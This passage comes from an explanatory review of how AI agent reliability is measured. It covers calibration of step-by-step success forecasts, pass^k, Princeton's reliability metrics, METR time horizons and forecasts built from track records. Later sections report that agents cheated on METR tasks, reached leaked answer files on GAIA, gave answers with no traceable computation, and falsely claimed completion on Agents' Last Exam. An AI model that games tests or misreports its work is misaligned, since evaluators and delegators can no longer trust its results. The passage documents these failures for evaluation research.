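The formula also shows why long tasks are hard. If each step has a 1% chance of failure, a 100-step run succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of success falls to about half after 69 steps. To finish 90% of its 100-step runs, the agent would need a failure chance of about 0.1% per step.

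All of this assumes that one failed step ruins the run, which isn't true of an agent that can retry a failed database query. The product would hold by definition if a step counted as successful whenever the run could still succeed after it, but nobody can observe that label while the agent is working, and estimating it again requires estimating whether the run will succeed.

Estimating survival factors for late steps also takes many labelled runs, because only runs without an earlier failure provide evidence about them. If 5% of the remaining runs fail at each step, about 358 of 1,000 labelled runs remain after 20 steps and 77 after 50.

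In practice, overconfidence at each step may cause larger forecasting errors than ignoring dependence between steps. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, answer chains of four unrelated questions, where a chain succeeds only if all four answers are right. On school mathematics problems in one shared conversation, 42% of the chains succeeded. Multiplying the model's true accuracies at the four positions gives 37%, so ignoring dependence made the forecast slightly too low. Multiplying the model's stated confidences gave an average forecast of 84%.

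Dependence is stronger when later steps use the results of earlier ones. Lin and colleagues measured it on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with a built-in planner that can measure the agent's distance from its goal. They counted a step as correct if it didn't increase that distance. For an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B, 62% of runs had no wrong step in the first 20, while multiplying the separate step rates gave 49%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 27% and 14%. The product was again too low, so an operator whose multiplied forecasts are far too high should first check the step confidences.

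### Calibration at checkpoints

Most operators have no planner to label individual steps and learn only whether the whole run succeeded. They can ask the agent after every step for the probability that the whole task will succeed, and compare each forecast with the final outcome. The forecasts must be calibrated at each step number separately, among the runs that reach that step.

Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), which is the ordinary calibration error with the forecast at each step of a run treated as a separate case. A ten-step run therefore supplies ten cases with the same outcome, and longer runs count for more. Because cases from the same run aren't independent, computing a confidence interval requires resampling whole runs.

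The measure is weaker than the definition because it pools all the steps. Suppose an agent forecasts a 0.6 chance of success in 100 runs at step 1, and 80 of them succeed. At step 5 it forecasts 0.6 in 100 runs, and 40 succeed. Across both steps, 60% of the cases succeed, so the pooled error is zero, though the agent is 20 points too pessimistic at step 1 and 20 points too optimistic at step 5. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap at each step, which is the mean forecast minus the success rate.

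### Asking an agent for a forecast at every step

They tested this on 300 questions from HotpotQA. The agent, again running on Qwen2.5-32B, could search for an article by title or finish with an answer, and had at most six steps. It succeeded on 65.7% of the questions and produced 954 forecasts during the runs.

A useful forecast should beat one that ignores the agent's work, so the agent's forecasts were compared with a baseline that used only the step number. The baseline had a lower calibration error (0.046, compared with 0.125), but the agent was slightly better at ranking successes above failures (AUROC 0.591, compared with 0.562). Neither difference was clear after correcting for the number of comparisons. The baseline's low calibration error is also less impressive because its forecasts were nearly constant.

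The error of 0.125 averages over a large shift in bias:

| Step | Runs that reached it | Mean forecast | Success rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.490 | 0.657 | −0.166 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.634 | 0.659 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.842 | 0.680 | +0.163 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.624 | 0.345 | +0.278 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.559 | 0.276 | +0.283 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.453 | 0.133 | +0.320 |

The agent's confidence fell after step 3, but its success rate fell faster, because most runs still going at that point were going badly. Fitting isotonic regression to all the steps together lowered the pooled error to 0.028 but widened the gap at step 6 to +0.414. An operator who looked only at the pooled error would wrongly think the problem was solved.

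Run length can also make a forecast look better than it is. Runs that took exactly three steps succeeded 77% of the time, and those that reached step six succeeded 13% of the time. A baseline that used the run's total length had an AUROC of 0.645, higher than the agent's own, but nobody knows the total length until the run ends.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same questions more accurately, with a success rate of 71.7%, but its forecasts were worse calibrated, with an error of 0.248. It was overconfident at every step, and the signed gap grew from about +0.25 early to +0.61 late, though the late group had only 13 forecasts. Its forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did, but the step number carried almost no information because the runs were short and similar.

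On ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps, the ranking result reversed. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in about half of its 512 runs. Its signed gap went from −0.12 over the first ten steps to +0.42 over the last ten. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.533, far below the 0.755 of the step number, which is a useful predictor there because successful runs tend to finish early.

Llama-3.1-8B did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.293, so its forecasts tended to be higher for runs that failed. Pooling early and late forecasts probably explains part of this. The gaps imply that its average forecast rose from roughly 0.6 early to more than 0.8 late, and most of the late forecasts came from failed runs. Isotonic regression brought its pooled calibration error below 0.001 by giving nearly every case the same forecast, as Agent A did in the earlier example.

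The ALFWorld runs also show that a warning has to come early. Among runs with a wrong step, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama, and both models' average confidence in that step was above 0.84. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later returned to where it had been before the error, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used to undo the error. Harder games may also produce both more errors and more failures.

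### Forecasts before, during and after a coding task

Models can be overconfident even about short tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict, before trying each of 1,140 short Python tasks, whether they would solve it. Every model overestimated its success rate. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

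In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied 100 longer tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent must fix real software, typically by changing several files. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during the run, and after seeing the finished patch. It could read the code but not run it.

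| Model | Actual success | Forecast at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Before the work began, Gemini's forecasts of success averaged 99%. All three models gave lower estimates while observing the run, then higher ones after seeing a complete patch. The drop was of little use for predicting the outcome, because it was about as large in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's estimates fell slightly more in its successful runs (46 points) than in its failed ones (38 points).

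The two studies placed their checkpoints differently, which may explain why Kaddour and colleagues found falling confidence while Lin and colleagues found that forecasts become too optimistic late in a run. Kaddour and colleagues used fractions of each run's total length, so all 100 runs count at every checkpoint and the success rate stays the same. At a fixed step number, only the runs still going count, and a growing share of these will fail as the step number rises. A person watching a live run can only use fixed step numbers, because the run's total length isn't known yet.

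Forecasts made after reading the patch were no better at ranking tasks by their chance of success than forecasts made before the work began. The AUROC went from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be chance; the interval for GPT's first figure runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch is reassuring in itself. On a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the first forecast was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name that the underlying software used. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewer gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

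Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. For GPT, the instruction lowered forecasts by about the same amount on good and bad patches. Applying Platt scaling to the ordinary forecasts reduced the calibration error much further, to 0.01. For Claude, the instruction lowered forecasts by 16 points on bad patches and 8 points on good ones, and the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though this too could be chance. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, having correctly noticed that another function would still leave the new field out of the output.

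Models' favoritism toward their own work doesn't explain their overconfidence. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident about every model's patches.

### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

An operator can fit a model that predicts success from the record of the run, instead of asking the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) does this with a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which requires the token probabilities for everything the agent wrote and a few hundred runs labeled with their outcomes.

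The operator first computes simple statistics of the token probabilities, such as the mean, spread, minimum and entropy, both within each step and across steps. This turns a run of any length into 48 numbers, which fall into four families:

- how confidence changes from one step to the next
- how much it fluctuates within a step
- its values at the first and last steps
- the structure of the run, such as the number of steps and tokens

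The operator then fits weights that turn these numbers into a probability of success, using the same kind of formula as a linear probe. With 48 weights and at most 500 runs, the fit could easily pick up noise, so it includes a penalty on large weights. One version keeps all 48 features. The reduced version uses a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, which usually leaves 15 to 25 features.

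Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks with 165 to 500 tasks each. Seven were sets of questions, which the agent could answer with code and web search, and the eighth was GAIA, which requires planning and several tools. A language model that saw the correct answers supplied the labels, and it agreed with human experts in 90–95% of the cases they checked. Here are the results on factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a set of very hard expert questions (HLE), with calibration error first and AUROC second:

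| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.656 / 0.614 |
| Last step's token probabilities, rescaled | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.436 / 0.628 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration, reduced | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

The middle row is the fairer comparison because it also uses labelled runs. It applies temperature scaling, a version of Platt scaling that divides the log-odds by a single number. On SimpleQA, temperature scaling has nearly the same calibration error as the full method, so the 48 features mainly improve ranking there. Temperature scaling can lower a high confidence toward 0.5 but not below it, which probably explains why it did so badly on HLE, where most runs fail.

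The calibration error of 0.031 on HLE also needs careful interpretation, because a constant forecast of 0.1 would get the same Brier score, 0.090, if one run in ten succeeded. The ranking results are better evidence that the features carry information. In results not shown in the table, the reduced version's AUROC was 0.82 on competition mathematics, 0.73 on HotpotQA and 0.69 on GAIA.

The most informative feature most often came from the first or last step. On GPQA, nearly all the weight went to such features, while on SimpleQA it was spread more evenly across the feature families. A method that depends on the last step works only on finished runs, so it can't be used to stop one halfway. Zhang and colleagues argue that the same statistics could be computed on an unfinished run, but that use would need its own test against the step number.

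A model fitted on one dataset isn't always well calibrated on others. The model fitted on SimpleQA had a calibration error of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than one fitted on HotpotQA itself (0.082). On GPQA its error was 0.304, about three times that of a model fitted there. A model fitted on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, had an error of 0.504 on HLE.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted one general model on all seven question sets and applied it to GAIA. It was better calibrated than a model fitted on GAIA's own 165 tasks (calibration error of 0.118, compared with 0.142) but worse at separating successes from failures (AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.686). Its Brier score of 0.245 was only slightly better than the 0.25 obtained by always predicting a 50% chance of success.

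### Training confidence against the final outcome

The remaining approach is to change the agent so that its own forecasts improve. Damani and colleagues rewarded a model for honest confidence in the answer it had just given. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applies the same idea to whole runs. At every step, the agent states its confidence *c_t* that the run will eventually succeed. When the run ends with outcome *Y*, each of those steps earns

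$$1-(c_t-Y)^2 .$$

This reward is based on the Brier score, so it is highest on average when the agent reports, at each step, the true probability of eventual success given what has happened so far. The labels require no extra work, because the training method, GRPO, already runs several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Hathidara first trained it on recorded runs from three text environments. The AUROC of its step confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld (a set of text adventure games) and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop (simulated online shopping). A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, which is better than the trained agent's confidence on ALFWorld and TextWorld.

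Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live runs in ALFWorld, using four variants of the reward. The calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent still solved about 20% of tasks. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Failed runs last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's mean confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. The four trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054, compared with 0.054 for a constant forecast of 0.057.

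The first three steps are a better test because the step number barely predicts the outcome there. On those steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Hathidara trained each variant only once, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

An agent's confidence at a given step can predict success because it reflects how easy the task is or how well the current attempt is going. To separate the two, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. In the first three steps, the untrained agent's confidence distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.61. The trained agents scored between 0.59 and 0.66, which was not reliably different. After training, the agent was better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, often from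 the first step, but no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one. Someone delegating work could use this confidence to decide which tasks to hand over, but it would be little help in deciding whether to abandon an attempt and start again.

Results were more hopeful on TextWorld, where training raised the AUROC for comparing attempts at the same task by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run.

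## Measuring an agent by repeated and altered tests

An airline can test an agent before letting it handle real refunds. Such tests usually produce an average success rate, which can be the same for two quite different agents. Suppose Agents C and D both average 80%. Agent C has an 80% chance of success on every task, while Agent D always solves the same 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest.

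Repeated runs show the difference. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If the agent solves task *t* with probability *p_t* and there are *T* tasks, then

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[1-(1-p_t)^k\bigr],\qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k}.$$

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
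| Average success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.9997 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

Agent C is the better choice when someone can tell which try worked, such as when a good test suite checks several patches. For refunds, pass^k matters more, because five passengers with the same request should all get the right answer. D's failures are also easier to manage, because once the airline knows which requests D can't handle, it can send those to a person.

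Real agents fall between these extremes. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. It passed 19.3% of runs, with at least one pass on 24 tasks (28%) but five passes on only 12 (14%). About 22% of the variance in its scores came from differences between runs of the same task, so a comparison based on single runs partly reflects chance.

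Estimating pass^k from few runs takes care. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, those runs form ten pairs, and both runs succeed in six of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the success rate instead gives 0.64, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

### The twelve Princeton metrics

An agent's runs can differ in more than whether they succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve metrics for Princeton's testing framework. Together they form a reliability profile, a set of separate measurements of how an agent behaves over repeated and altered tests. Each metric is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The metrics fall into four groups taken from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

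**Consistency** has four metrics. Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task succeed or fail together. If *p̂_t* is the share of runs that succeed on task *t*, that task's score is

$$(2\hat p_t-1)^2 .$$

A task scores 1 if all its runs agree and 0 if half of them succeed, and the metric is the average over all tasks. Two more metrics compare the agent's actions between runs. One compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other compares their order by counting the edits needed to turn one list into the other. Suppose an agent finds the booking, checks the fare rules and pays in one run, but checks the rules before finding the booking in another. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. Two of the three actions must be substituted to make the lists match, so the order scores 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33. Resource consistency covers costs, time and similar quantities.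 Its score is *e*^(−*v*), where *v* is the average, over these quantities, of the standard deviation divided by the mean. If *v* is 0.25, the score is about 0.78.

**Robustness** compares the success rate under altered conditions with the ordinary one:

$$R=\min\!\left(\frac{\text{success rate under altered conditions}}{\text{ordinary success rate}},\,1\right)$$

Its three metrics cover faults in the tools, changes in data formats and rephrased instructions. An agent that falls from 20% to 19% scores 0.95, while one that falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.80, even though the second is still far more useful.

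**Predictability** concerns the confidence the agent states after finishing a task. Its metrics are the AUROC, one minus the calibration error, and one minus the Brier score.

**Safety** has two metrics, both based on a language model's reading of each run. Compliance, *S*_comp, is the share of tasks on which the agent broke none of a list of rules, such as verifying a customer's identity. Harm severity, *S*_harm, is one minus the average severity of the worst breach, counting only tasks with a breach. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The combined score is one minus the chance of a breach times its average severity:

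$$R_{\text{saf}}=1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

### The error in outcome consistency

The formula for outcome consistency used to be different. The February 2026 preprint and Princeton's *Methodology* gave each task the score

$$1-\frac{\hat\sigma_t^2}{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)+\epsilon},\qquad \hat\sigma_t^2=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(y_{t,k}-\hat p_t)^2 ,$$

where *K* is the number of runs, *y* is the outcome label of each run, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When the outcomes are only 0 and 1, the squared differences always add up to *K p̂_t*(1 − *p̂_t*). The fraction is therefore *K*/(*K* − 1), apart from the effect of *ε*, whenever a task has both successes and failures. With five runs it is 1.25, so every mixed task scores −0.25, whether the agent succeeded once or four times.

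Princeton's software then raised negative scores to zero, so a task scored 1 if all its runs agreed and 0 otherwise. The metric was therefore the share of tasks with unanimous outcomes. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, a results page for one model, gives an outcome consistency of 0.538 on a set of 26 tasks, which is consistent with unanimous outcomes on 14 of them.

Four readers reported the error, and the final version of the paper corrects the formula. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, attributes the error to dividing by *K* − 1 instead of *K*, but that alone doesn't explain it. Changing only the divisor to *K* would make the fraction 1 and give every mixed task a score of 0. The correction works because it also replaces the denominator with 0.25, the largest variance that a set of successes and failures can have. The score is then 1 − 4*p̂_t*(1 −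 *p̂_t*), which equals (2*p̂_t* − 1)². With five runs, a task with one or four successes now scores 0.36, and one with two or three scores 0.04.

The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. For a task with a true success probability of *p*, its expected value is

$$(2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}.$$

A task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing on each run scores 0.2 on average with five runs, but would score zero with unlimited runs. Princeton chose to describe the observed runs rather than estimate what more runs would show, so scores are comparable only between tests with the same number of runs.

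An agent that fails a task every time also gets the maximum score for outcome consistency on that task. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of 15.

### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA's 165 tasks and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Advani used. Each agent tried every task five times under ordinary conditions. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's text, to zero where the model allowed it. They acknowledge that this may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

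For the altered tests, GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction, with the typos and abbreviations of real users. Format changes included "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00". Each tool call also had a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout. The dashboard gives these ranges across the 15 agents:

| Group | Metric | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Success rate | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | Outcome | 0.55 | 0.87 |
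| | Mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| | Order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| | Resources | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| | Changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| | Rephrased instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | One minus calibration error | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| | AUROC | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| | One minus Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| | Harm severity | 0.39 | 0.88 |

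Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination has improved much less. The most accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds 80.0% of the time but has an AUROC of only 0.54, so its confidence barely helps a delegator find the 20% of attempts that failed. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse at discrimination than older ones.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. The models tended to take similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order, which matters to someone who has to audit the runs.

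Agents coped better with broken tools than with reworded instructions, but this result is weaker than it looks because few of the faults reached the agents. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. About 10% of faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would then end in an error, or about 2% of all calls. That may explain why eight of the 15 agents score 1.00 for tool faults.

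On tau-bench, the most common safety breach was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke fewer rules but still had occasional serious breaches.

### The overall score and the place of safety

Princeton's overall reliability score is the average of three scores, for consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency is the average of outcome, action and resource scores, so the two action metrics together count for one third of it. Predictability is one minus the Brier score, and robustness is the average of its three metrics. The top agent on the dashboard scores 0.82 for consistency, 0.84 for predictability and 0.94 for robustness, which average 0.87.

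Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of new models raised accuracy much more than reliability. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for example, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. But the overall reliability score is a weak basis for comparing the two rates of progress. Robustness makes up a third of the score and has little room to rise, since even the least accurate agent scores 0.92 on it. The overall score also has a correlation of 0.92 with the success rate across the 15 agents. Much of this correlation comes from the Brier score, which tends to improve as the success rate rises.

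Safety is left out of the average because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that causes serious harm on 1% of tasks and none on the others has a safety score of 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating safety as a hard requirement that good results elsewhere can't offset.

The separate safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Minor breaches on 4% of tasks, each with a severity of 0.25, also give 0.99. The severity weights can be lenient too. The instructions for the language model that judges the runs call exposure of personal data "high" severity, rated 6 to 8 out of 10, but the metric converts those ratings to a medium weight of 0.5. An operator with a low tolerance for such errors should therefore read the individual breaches.

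### Time horizons

A success rate also depends on how hard the tasks are. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, takes task length into account by reporting a 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a person would need to do the task. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon isn't how long the agent can keep running.

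The idea is to test an agent on tasks of many lengths and fit a curve that falls as tasks get longer. If *t* is the human time, *h* the 50% horizon and *β* the steepness of the fall, an S-shaped curve of this kind is

$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}} .$$

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 0.8. The odds of success there are 4 to 1, so the horizon is *h*/4^(1/*β*), or a quarter of the 50% horizon if *β* = 1. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model. With *β* = 1, its 80% horizon would be about 40 minutes and its 99% horizon less than two minutes. With *β* = 0.8, its 80% horizon would be about 29 minutes.

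The 80% horizon is the relevant one for someone who needs an agent to succeed four times in five. Horizons for very high success rates are hard to read off the curve because small changes in its shape shift them a lot. The estimates are also uncertain; METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 75 to 350 minutes. A horizon also doesn't show whether an agent solves half the tasks of a given length every time or all of them half the time.

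### When a recorded success isn't a success

The outcome labels can matter even more than the choice of measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three 50% horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
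| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, so the interval became very wide. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR considered none of the three figures robust. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which suits a delegator who wants the task done as intended.

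Wrong answer keys can make some measures in a profile look worse and others look better. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of tau-bench's original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. An agent that solves a task with a wrong key and reports high confidence may look overconfident because its correct answer is marked wrong. If this happens on every run, the agent also looks perfectly consistent. On the corrected set, success rates and calibration improved, but consistency did not reliably improve.

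Another weakness of GAIA's labels was that agents could reach the answers. Princeton researchers found that each task's folder held a file containing the correct answer, that file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and that agents often went straight to websites with copies of the answers. They blocked these routes and added a software component whose absence had made every task with a certain type of spreadsheet fail. Success rates measured before these fixes reflected faults in the test as well as the agent's ability.

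Sediqin and colleagues looked for problems like these in individual results. They ran five models on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam and accepted a recorded pass only if it met four conditions:

- The benchmark's own grading program, run again on the saved output, confirmed the pass.
- The values in the answer could be traced to a calculation or a legitimate source.
- The agent made no serious false claim about having completed the task.
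- Five runs of the task all ended in the same category: pass, partial success or failure.

To trace a value, they searched for it in the output of commands the agent had run, the material it had read, and the text it had typed. If a correct value appeared only in typed text, or nowhere before the answer, a language model judged it. The value could be rejected only if the task required a calculation and a majority of three votes went against it.

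Among the passes that could be graded again, 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 had no traceable computation behind them, compared with 1 of Claude Opus 5's 22. Sediqin and colleagues checked by hand all 49 GPT-5.6 Sol runs that were judged to have no traceable computation, including runs that didn't pass, and agreed with every judgment. A missing trace doesn't prove that the agent meant to cheat. The method also misses values that an agent invents and then prints with a script. It caught only 2 of 45 correct answers that the researchers planted this way.

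False claims of completion were also common. Among 97 tasks, the study confirmed 17 for Claude Opus 5 and 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. About half of Sonnet's were milder overclaims, such as saying that all checks had passed when the agent's own figures showed that some had not.

Only 19 of 84 recorded passes, or 23%, met all four conditions. The other 77% weren't necessarily wrong. Some failed because nobody could rerun the grading program, although excluding those raises the figure only to 26%. Others failed because later runs gave different results, even if the recorded output was correct. A delegator who already has the output cares mainly whether it is correct, but one deciding whether to assign the next task should also consider how results vary between runs.

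On tasks with unstable results, a recorded pass was usually a lucky run, and every model's later scores on such tasks were lower on average. The measure of stability also varied between sets of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed category on 25% of 87 tasks in one set, and on 46% in another set that used 50 of the same tasks. Five runs per task are evidently too few to measure stability precisely.

The results were better on Terminal-Bench, where programs test the final state of a computer after the agent has worked on it. Of 180 recorded passes by five models, 76 (42%) met all the conditions. Instability was the main problem there, as 68 passes became failures in at least one other run. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 27 of its 47 passes accepted.

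Models now pass more of Agents' Last Exam. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, at 45.9% of 122 tasks. That rate doesn't measure how many of the passes would meet the same four conditions.

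## From a track record to a forecast for the next task

A benchmark score describes how an agent did on the benchmark's tasks. An airline that has used an agent for some time also has the agent's track record, the history of its past tasks with their outcome labels, and can use it to forecast whether the agent will get the next task right. If the agent got 18 of 20 refunds right, the obvious forecast for the next one is a 90% chance of success. A record of 180 right out of 200 would give the same forecast with ten times as much evidence.

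### The beta-binomial estimate

Assume for now that every refund has the same unknown chance of success *p*, and that one outcome doesn't affect another. The simplest starting point is a uniform prior, which treats all values of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* tasks, Bayes' rule gives each value a weight proportional to *p^s*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*). These weights form a beta distribution, and its mean is the forecast for the next task:

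$$\Pr(\text{next task succeeds})=\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}=\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the record. The forecast is therefore 19/22, or 0.864, after 18 successes in 20, and 181/202, or 0.896, after 180 in 200. The prior matters less as the record grows. For an agent with no record, the forecast is 0.5. If the airline knows that similar agents succeed about 80% of the time, it could start from eight imaginary successes and two failures instead.

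The two records differ more in their uncertainty than in their means. The chance that the agent's true success rate is below 0.8 is 18% after 18 successes in 20, but less than 0.1% after 180 in 200.

This uncertainty changes the forecast for a batch of tasks. If the airline hands over ten more refunds after the first 20, raising 0.864 to the tenth power gives a 0.231 chance that all ten succeed. The correct figure is 0.296:

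$$\frac{19}{22}\cdot\frac{20}{23}\cdot\frac{21}{24}\cdots\frac{28}{31}\approx 0.296 .$$

The ten refunds share the same unknown *p*, so each success is evidence that the agent is better than the airline thought, and the forecast for the next refund rises. By the tenth refund, after nine more successes, the forecast is 28/31, or 0.903. These forecasts are the same survival factors that apply to the steps of a run, used here for a series of tasks. With 180 successes in 200, the airline knows *p* much more precisely, so ten more outcomes would change its forecast little. The correct probability that all ten refunds succeed is then 0.342, close to the 0.334 from simple multiplication.

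### How many tests can show that failures are rare

A record without failures doesn't show that the agent never fails. If the failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$f=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Twenty refunds without a failure therefore leave room for a failure rate of about 14%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, or about 4,700 if one of them fails.

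Engineers met this problem long ago in software for critical systems. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned that the dependability required of such software is often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. Their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that the paper began with requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly called the levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

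Few agents need to be that reliable, but even 3,000 labelled refunds may be hard to collect before the operator changes the model.

### When the next task differs from the past ones

Even a correctly labeled record can give too high a forecast if the past tasks were easier than the coming ones. Suppose 15 of the airline's 20 refunds were simple and all succeeded, while only three of the five complicated ones succeeded. The uniform prior gives a forecast of 16/17, or 0.94, for a simple refund and 4/7, or 0.57, for a complicated one. If complicated refunds make up 70% of next month's work, the expected success rate is 0.68, compared with the forecast of 0.864 from the whole record.

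When difficulty varies continuously, a curve can replace the two groups. A standard model from educational testing gives each agent an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a-d .$$

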